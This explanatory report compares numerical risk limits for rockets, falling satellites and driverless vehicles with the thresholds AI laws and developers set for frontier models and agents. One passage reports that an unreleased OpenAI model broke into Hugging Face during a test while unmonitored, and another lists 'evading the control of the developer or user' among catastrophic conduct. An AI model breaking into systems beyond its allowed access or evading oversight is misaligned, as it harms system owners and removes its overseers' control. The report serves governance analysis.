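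ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected to the rounding because it allowed private launches 50% more risk than the Air Force and NASA did. The FAA answered that the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. The Delta II rocket, for example, had failed nine times in 227 launches, and accepted methods gave failure probabilities ranging from under 2% to over 4% for its next flight. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust the second digit, but it doesn't explain why the rounding should favour the operator. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 × 10^-5, which, even with rounding, would have kept the total below 95 × 10^-6. The FAA rejected this limit as too precise, although it also has only one significant digit.

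The FAA refused a request from the rocket company Blue Origin to raise the limit to 1 × 10^-3, but it gave launch and re-entry separate limits. Previously, a vehicle that went into orbit and came back had to keep the whole mission within one limit. Now it could use the full limit once for launch and again for re-entry. The agency reasoned that re-entry is a separate event that happens only if the launch succeeds. It also promised to review the limit periodically and to consider the number of launches, among other factors.

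### Satellites that fall one at a time

Operators dispose of many old satellites by letting them fall into the atmosphere, where they mostly or completely burn up. This removes objects that could collide with others in orbit, but any pieces that survive can hit people on the ground. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that the risk of a casualty from each re-entry should be below 1 in 10,000. At the time, nobody was operating a constellation of thousands of satellites that each last about five years.

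Congress asked the FAA to assess the danger from large satellite constellations, and the agency published its findings in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). It assumed that companies would complete 12 proposed constellations by 2035 and replace the satellites on schedule. If debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry, about 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the ground each year, injuring or killing 0.6 people on average.

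This could happen even if each satellite met the guideline. FAA's *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations* (2021), a preliminary study for the same project, lists the planned size and lifetime of each constellation. Based on those figures, almost 10,000 satellites would re-enter the atmosphere each year. With that many re-entries, 0.6 casualties a year works out to an average risk of about 6 in 100,000 per satellite, below the limit of 10 in 100,000. If every satellite were exactly at the limit, there would be about one casualty a year.

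Falling debris could also destroy an airliner. The FAA estimated that the chance of this in 2035 would be 0.0007 per year, or about once in 1,400 years, assuming that any fragment able to injure a person could also bring down an aircraft. If the aircraft carried 150 people, this would average about 0.1 deaths a year, though the deaths would all occur in one rare accident.

Such forecasts vary a good deal. Ailor (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that later worked on the FAA's study, estimated up to one casualty on the ground every ten years and one collision with an aircraft about every 200 years. The FAA's casualty estimate is six times Ailor's, while its estimate for aircraft collisions is one-seventh of Ailor's.

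SpaceX demanded that the FAA retract its report. According to AVweb's *SpaceX Denies Public At Risk From Starlink Debris*, the company called the analysis "deeply flawed" because it relied on 23-year-old data about Iridium satellites, which, unlike Starlink satellites, were not designed to burn up completely. An independent tracker had counted 358 discarded Starlinks, and nobody had reported debris from them on the ground.

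The record of those 358 satellites only modestly supports SpaceX's case. The FAA's forecast implies about three surviving fragments per satellite, so roughly 1,000 would have come down, most of them in the sea or on empty land where nobody would find them. SpaceX's argument about design is stronger, and the FAA had partly anticipated it. Starlink accounted for over 85% of the forecast risk, but the FAA acknowledged that the increase would be minimal if the satellites burned up entirely, as SpaceX had told regulators they would. The remaining risk would then be less than 0.09 casualties a year, or less than one every 11 years. The agency recommended a definitive evaluation to settle the question.

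The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, limits the risk from each spacecraft to 1 in 10,000. The FAA pointed out that this limit doesn't account for the cumulative risk from a constellation. The limit also doesn't cover the rockets. A stack of 60 early Starlink satellites weighed just over 17 tons, while the rocket stage that carried them into orbit weighed over 25 tons and could also fall back.

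If a regulator instead allowed each constellation one expected casualty per century, SpaceX's planned second generation of Starlink, with 6,000 satellites re-entering each year, would have to keep the risk from each satellite below 1 in 600,000. But Boeing's proposed constellation, with only 13 re-entries a year, could allow a risk of about 1 in 1,300 from each satellite, much looser than the present limit. As with air pollution, the regulator would need to limit both the risk from each source and the total.

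US government guidelines from 2019 already recommend that government programmes limit the cumulative casualty risk from a large constellation, but they do not bind private companies. The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it could consider cumulative risk when it reviews a rocket's payload, though it would first have to change its regulations. It would not do so if the FCC or the Department of Commerce began regulating the danger from falling constellation satellites.

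The FAA would also have no authority over satellites that a foreign company launched from another country. If an operator launched part of a constellation from the United States and the rest elsewhere, the FAA could rule on only part of the total. In August 2026, its safety criteria still applied to one launch or re-entry at a time, with no yearly limit on casualties.

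## How are limits set for self-driving vehicles?

A self-driving vehicle, like an AI agent, makes a great many decisions that nobody approves individually, such as when to brake or change lanes, and a whole fleet may run the same software. Self-driving vehicles already have to satisfy safety regulators, unlike most AI agents. The European Union suggests a number for the acceptable death rate, while Britain compares the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver. The United States sets no limit in advance but can make a company fix a vehicle that proves unsafe.

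### The EU's one in ten million per hour

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles for sale in the EU. Manufacturers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accidents involving European buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

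In the footnote, the Commission calls this figure "indicative". A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable service. The figure is therefore one way to express a comparison with human drivers. It happens to equal the total that British regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures in an airliner, but they were counting crashes that could each kill everyone aboard, whereas the Commission counts deaths.

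The number of deaths that this rate permits depends on how many vehicles there are and how long they drive:

| Hours driven per vehicle per day | Deaths a year, 1,000 vehicles | Deaths a year, 1 million vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a typical private car) | 0.04 | 37 |
| 10 (a busy taxi) | 0.4 | 365 |
| 24 (the maximum) | 0.9 | 876 |

A fleet of a thousand busy taxis exactly at the limit would kill one person about every three years, and a fleet of a million would kill one person a day. A passenger who rode an hour a day in either fleet would have at most a 1 in 27,000 chance of dying each year, which is within the range that Britain's HSE considers tolerable for the public.

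A limit on deaths per hour is also more lenient for slow vehicles. A shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour takes three times as long to cover a route as one that averages 30, so it could cause three times as many deaths per mile and still meet the limit.

The EU has also restricted the number of vehicles, though for a different reason. Since 2022 manufacturers have been able to sell driverless vehicles under a scheme that exempts them from some of the usual rules, but buyers can register no more than 1,500 of each type a year. If those 1,500 were busy taxis operating at the risk limit, they would cause about 0.5 deaths a year. But the cap applies only to new registrations, so after five years there could be 7,500 vehicles of one type, causing almost three deaths a year. A second type would have its own allowance.

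*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap, starting with vehicles that park themselves at very low speed. It added safety requirements for these vehicles and left the suggested death rate unchanged.

Approval authorities can't measure on a test track a rate as low as one death in 10 million hours, so the 2022 regulation also includes driving tests. At speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, for example, a vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who walks into the road in plain view. If something hides the pedestrian until the last moment, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 kilometres an hour before it hits them.

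### As safe as a careful and competent driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle to drive itself until they have published a statement of safety principles and Parliament has approved it. The principles are meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

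The government published a draft for consultation in June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). It recounts that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

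"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than "average", because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a still higher standard. The department rejected this because nobody had defined a measurable one, and because it might delay vehicles that would save lives.

The department's call for evidence did not produce a clear definition of "careful and competent". The department proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test, based on a driver good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

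The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers, but this is doubtful. A short driving test works for people because an examiner can assume that someone who copes with ordinary traffic will also recognise an overturned lorry. Software could pass the same test and still fail in a rare situation that no human would find difficult. The Act partly guards against this by requiring ministers to assess the whole self-driving fleet's performance every year.

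In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules require these vehicles to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft contained no numerical performance limits, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Instead, the manufacturer must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and must monitor its vehicles once they are on the road.

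The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the human standard "cannot currently be quantified". Under proposed guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard, and no method would be presumed better than another. This flexibility would allow a manufacturer to choose the comparison that makes its vehicles look best.

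One version of the rules is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

### Recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026 no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving. Sidley expected that the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN rules into its own law.

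The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies largely on its authority over safety defects. A manufacturer that discovers one must report it and fix it free of charge, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall if the manufacturer does not act. No particular death rate triggers a recall. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about failing wheels on General Motors trucks, that a "significant" number of failures could show a defect. The court defined "significant" as more than de minimis (trivial), with the number depending on the facts of each case.

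A single software fault can affect a whole fleet, as a recall by Waymo, a sister company of Google, shows. In December 2023, one of Waymo's driverless taxis hit a pickup truck in Phoenix that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. Waymo's software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Neither crash injured anyone.

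Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished in mid-January. In February it recalled the old software, which had run on 444 vehicles. If one human driver misjudges a towed truck, the next driver is not much more likely to do the same, but every Waymo taxi had the same fault.

Shared software also lets engineers correct every vehicle within weeks. But a recall can't help until someone finds the fault. The fleet may keep driving while engineers prepare a fix, and a million busy taxis would drive 90 million hours in nine days.

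### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of all people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. The table shows how many crashes would be expected if those people had driven the same distance. Some figures are calculated from the company's percentages.

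| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

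These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

There is good evidence that the overall reduction is real. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data. The results have held up as the fleet grew. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Newer cars explain little of the difference. When researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

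The way crashes are counted can distort comparisons between driverless fleets and human drivers. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The operator of a driverless fleet normally counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If an analyst compared that rate with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look 1.8 times as dangerous. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

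The record has important limits. The comparison covers city streets in places with little snow, and leaves out motorways. It combines all versions of the software, so a dangerous fault in the latest version could take time to show up in the average. It also compares Waymo with the average of all drivers, including drunk ones, rather than with the careful and competent driver in British law. Waymo has compared its software with an alert, sober driver in simulations, but it cannot easily do the same with real crash rates because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and sober.

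### How many miles would it take to measure deaths?

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. It has also simulated fatal crashes that happened to human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence that the software can avoid mistakes people make, but it provides little information about mistakes that only software would make.

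In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a self-driving fleet would need to drive to demonstrate a low death rate. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would be expected to have three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of none. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

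Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles and 400 years to cover about 8.8 billion. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover those distances in about 16 months and 42 years.

By June 2026 Waymo's vehicles had driven almost 275 million miles, but they had been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi. Waymo's software did not cause that crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that somebody else caused. A fleet would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test with one death, and about 580 million with two.

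The EU's suggested limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour would be even harder to check. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet it takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Waymo's entire record comes to 18 million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour.

### Is "safer than a human" a good standard?

The main argument for comparing self-driving vehicles with human drivers is that banning a fleet safer than human drivers would lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

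This argument assumes that the driverless vehicles replace human driving. The standard limits only the rate of harm, so total harm can rise if people travel more. By Waymo's own figures, its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. Waymo gives a much lower threshold, arguing that its vehicles could increase total crashes only if they increased overall driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic.

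A fleet that was 20% safer per mile than human drivers could drive only 1.25 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before the safety gain disappeared. Taxis drive empty between passengers, which could use up the extra quarter of a mile. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home, the trip replaces no human driving, so nearly all of its risk is additional. Britain's requirement that roads become safer overall addresses this problem, but a test of each vehicle's behaviour cannot show whether a fleet meets that requirement.

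The human standard also changes over time. Britain aims to reduce deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays the same, a vehicle that matches today's average driver would be almost three times as dangerous as the average driver in 2035. A regulator would need to update the comparison regularly, including for vehicles already on the road.

Even if total harm falls, some people may face more risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians each year, and driverless vehicles would kill 10 people in cars and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but walking would become more dangerous. Careful drivers would also face more risk if they switched to a vehicle that was only as safe as the average driver, which is a good reason to prefer Britain's stricter standard.

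The European Commission forbids manufacturers to put the lives of people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside it. The British government planned a fairness principle to ensure that driverless vehicles did not make roads worse for vulnerable users, according to a briefing by the road safety group PACTS (2024).

Waymo's record so far shows large reductions in harm to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so its taxis do not seem to have shifted risk onto them. But such broad categories could hide a higher risk to a smaller group, such as wheelchair users. A regulator could require that the risk to each group be no higher than it was with human drivers, although checking this for small groups would take even more miles of driving.

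## What limits do AI laws and developers set now?

Neither the main AI laws nor the three leading developers set a maximum probability of harm, whether per action, per deployment or per year. California and New York define catastrophes by their size. The European Union requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a number. Developers mostly set capability thresholds and must add safeguards when a model reaches one.

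### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

Under California's law, the harm must come from a single incident and the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses 50 deaths in its criterion for major industrial accidents, but it adds a frequency limit of 1 in 5,000 a year.

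Under this definition, many small harms never add up to a catastrophe. The imaginary prescription agent described earlier harmed 100 patients a year, one at a time, so it would never harm 50 people in one incident. A faulty update that gave 1,000 patients the wrong dose on the same night might be large enough, but it probably still wouldn't qualify, because California counts only certain conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading the control of the developer or user.

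SB 53 also lets developers choose their own thresholds, but they must publish a framework explaining how they set them. According to Anterola and colleagues, California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for missing a standard that applies to everyone. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break. The law places no duties on a bank or hospital that only runs agents on another company's model.

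### What the EU means by "acceptable"

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing. Their providers must reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. Providers must therefore consider hazards together, which the FAA's method for faulty aircraft does not require. But the Act does not explain how to add hazards up or how large the total may be.

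General-purpose models, which can power almost any agent, come under separate rules. The strictest of these apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold counts only the computation used in training, so it doesn't depend on how many copies of the model are running. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. Developers who sign it define their own risk levels, mainly in terms of capabilities, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

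Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. The US standards agency NIST recommends in its framework that companies determine their own "risk tolerances", as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. China's rules depend largely on whether a system can shape public opinion.

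The EU suggests a numerical risk limit for driverless vehicles, but it had accident records to base it on. Nobody has comparable records for everything a general-purpose agent might do.

### What developers' thresholds measure

A *capability threshold* is a description of something dangerous that a model can do. When a model reaches it, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. Anterola and colleagues cite a survey of 12 companies' safety policies, nine of which contained such thresholds. They compared the wording used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table summarises the lower threshold where a company has more than one, except that OpenAI's entry for AI research is its higher one:

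| Developer | Cyberattacks | Biological or chemical weapons | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important security flaws | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | None | The model gives significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research |
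| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress accelerates substantially |

Google DeepMind's thresholds come closest to a limit on risk, because they refer to expected harm, but they do not define how much harm counts as severe. None of the thresholds in the table depends on how many copies of a model will run or how many actions those copies will take.

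OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion in the two state laws. In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal definitions, so the company now has two very different thresholds for catastrophic harm.

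In September 2026 OpenAI classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra would have received the same classification even if OpenAI had planned to run only one copy.

A capability threshold also depends on the developer noticing what its model can do. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer suited the systems it was building.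 It also made monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and this monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

OpenAI now also wants structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case like those in the new UN vehicle rules, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to predict.

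GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy and dropped cyberattacks as a category, for which it had never settled on a threshold. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on risk reports and includes a procedure for external review.

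The difference between the policies showed in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack. Anthropic's policy had no cyberattack threshold that would require safeguards, but the company voluntarily limited access to the model.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

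*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes that companies connect the two kinds of limit by first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that decision to help set capability thresholds. Companies would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because developers can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate the harm that will follow.

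Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most $100 million a year to the harm from one kind of fraud. Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the harm is already $200 million a year. If the model affects only the success rate, the limit allows that rate to rise to 3%. The developer would look for a test score that corresponds to a 3% success rate and use that score as the capability threshold.

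But cheap agents may also let criminals try more often. If attempts rise to 50,000 and the success rate stays at 2%, the harm reaches $1 billion. The model has added eight times as much harm as the limit allows without reaching the capability threshold. A developer that sets a threshold this way therefore has to assume a number of attempts and revise the threshold when that number grows.

### The expected-harm model

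Anterola and colleagues tried to build a common threshold for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they estimate

expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

This is the earlier calculation, N × p, with the severity of each harm included. For each type of attack, they estimate it with and without AI and take the difference. They then add up the differences and multiply the total by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can be higher if anyone can download the model, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

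One analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Under its assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. The analysis compares this with the $1 billion figure in SB 53. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. If vetting customers cut exposure only to 10% of that level, the model would still add $6.8 billion.

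These numbers are uncertain. The $500 billion figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose the multipliers and many other inputs themselves. They are confident only that the figure for public access would exceed $1 billion, because this holds across the whole range.

That conclusion is less informative than it looks. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so any product that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would fail the test, possibly including a popular email service. The estimate also ignores AI's benefits to defenders, although Anterola and colleagues calculated that even if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from simple attacks, about $31 billion would remain.

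The comparison with SB 53 is also loose, as the researchers acknowledge. California's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total. About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, in millions of attacks that each do little damage. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the harm from AI-assisted cybercrime would fall outside the legal definition of a catastrophe. A yearly total better measures the public's losses, but $1 billion may be too low for a yearly limit.

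The model may also underestimate growth in attacks. It calculates the extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones, which makes sense while people have to launch them. Once agents can attack on their own, the number of attempts may depend more on how many agents are running than on how many criminals there are.

The researchers based their proposed threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, not on the dollar estimates. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

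The researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the threshold. But even one success in ten attempts meets that condition, so the requirement adds no protection. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of triggering the threshold in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The researchers want the number of attempts fixed in advance but do not propose one.

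### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues used the same formula for biological attacks but could not produce a defensible threshold. Analysts can check their estimates for cyberattacks against records of past attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that all three terms in the formula are guesses: how many people would try, how often they would succeed, and how many people they would harm.

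They break an attack into stages, such as planning it, obtaining the chemical or biological agent, preparing it and delivering it, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at planning and a 10% chance at each of the other three stages, which makes the overall chance 1 in 2,000. If an AI model made planning certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, because the physical work would be as hard as before.

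This is reassuring only if an attacker has just one route through each stage. An attacker with two independent ways to obtain the agent, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance of obtaining it. Laboratory automation could also make the physical stages easier. The researchers found no test that covered every stage, left room for models to improve, and had been validated outside the company that ran it.

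In Anthropic's trials, people planning with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With the next major model, Opus 4.5, the ratio rose to 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance.

Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could likewise depend on whether AI doubles an attacker's chance of success. This would limit relative risk. A model that raised the chance from one in a billion to two in a billion would reach the threshold, while one that raised it from 10% to 15% would not. A regulator that wanted to limit deaths would still need an estimate of the attacker's chance of success without AI.

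Their third threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, is based on the rate of progress rather than on harm. It applies if progress runs at five times its earlier rate for at least three months. They calculated that the rate with Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier one. Faster progress could make every other risk harder to manage, but nobody has enough experience of it to estimate how much harm it would cause.

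### Who adds up the risks?

Developers assess the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and automated research separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often combine these risks only implicitly or not at all. A model could therefore fall just under every threshold while its total risk exceeds what the developer would accept from any one source.

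The same problem arises between companies. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what other developers have already made available. This is sensible for one release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if ten developers each release a model that adds little to what the other nine offer, all ten can pass even though nobody has assessed the models' combined risk, and no single developer can set a limit on it.

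### Who should set the limit?

Levy and Perl argue that a public authority, not the developer, should set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests a system, because the choice is a value judgement. The authority would also define the conditions under which the system must work, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's camera. Engineers would then estimate the failure rate and compare it with the limit. Levy and Perl liken this limit to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel.

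In one example, an emergency braking system may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. The authority divides this allowance among causes of failure, giving more weight to conditions that drivers meet often. This allowance is a *risk budget*, a fixed total shared among the activities that use it up.

The example also shows how easily an authority could set the wrong limit. The braking limit is per hour, but the test measures failures per image. If the camera processed ten images a second and failed on one in a billion, it would fail about once in 28,000 hours. Levy and Perl do not explain how to convert one rate to the other. Their method also excludes deliberate attacks, and its statistical assumptions often fail for language models, so it could not yet certify most agents. These problems with the test do not weaken the case for a public decision.

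Developers know their systems and can react quickly, which is the best argument for letting them set the limits. Anthropic issued at least three versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while a public agency may need years to change a rule. But OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face shows that a developer can still be wrong about its own systems. Developers also compete, so each has a reason to choose thresholds that don't delay its next model, and the people at risk have no say. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before release.

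Sector regulators already know what counts as failure in their fields. A medicines regulator could set a limit for agents that renew prescriptions, and a financial regulator could set one for agents that move money. Each could base its limit on records of how often people make the same mistakes. But a general-purpose agent may do both jobs, so a fault in its underlying model could affect both sectors, and neither regulator would see the combined effect.

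Courts can judge each case on its facts, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator foresaw. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt. They also handle small losses poorly, because a customer who loses $20 to an agent's mistake will rarely sue, even if a million others have lost the same amount. Judges have been reluctant to set numerical risk limits, as in the vinyl chloride case.

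Levy and Perl are right that the basic choice should be public, at least for harms to people who never agreed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues concluded that regulators are ultimately best suited to set risk thresholds, although they saw a role for companies in the meantime. A national regulator could limit the total and the largest accidents, sector regulators could set rates for particular uses, and developers could work out what those limits imply for each model. The regulator would need to know how many actions agents take and how often they cause harm, but SB 53's definition of a catastrophe excludes most of the incidents that would show this.

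## In what unit should an agent's risk be limited?

A regulator that limits the harm from AI agents has to choose a unit for the limit. It could set the limit per action, per task, per affected person per year, or per year for a deployment or a whole fleet. The same agents can look safe in one unit and dangerous in another.

### Two deployments

Deployments A and B are imaginary. In Deployment A, a care company runs 50 agents that arrange appointments and renew prescriptions for 1,000 patients. Each agent takes 200 actions a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 2.5 million actions a year. Deployment B is a consumer health assistant that runs a million agents and affects 100 million people. Each agent takes 200 actions a day, every day, for a total of 73 billion actions a year.

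Suppose each action in either deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming one of these people, for example by putting them in hospital. These inputs do not describe any real agent.

| Unit | A | B | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | The operator or the model's provider |
| Task of 20 actions | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | The operator |
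| Deployment-year | 2.5 harms | 73,000 harms | The operator |
| Affected person-year (average) | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,370 | The operator, for its own customers |
| Fleet-year, if both use the same model | about 73,000 harms together | about 73,000 harms together | The model's developer, in part |

B causes 29,200 times as many harms as A, but A's average patient faces more than three times the risk of B's average user, because A's agents take 2,500 actions a year per person and B's take only 730. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per person would rule out A and allow B, while a cap of 100 harms per deployment would do the opposite.

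### Actions and tasks

Actions are the easiest unit to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's models. The researchers had no reliable way to tell which calls came from the same agent run, and they could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. A provider can therefore count actions across thousands of customers without knowing how many of those actions hurt anyone. An agent's operator is more likely to hear about harm, but only from its own customers.

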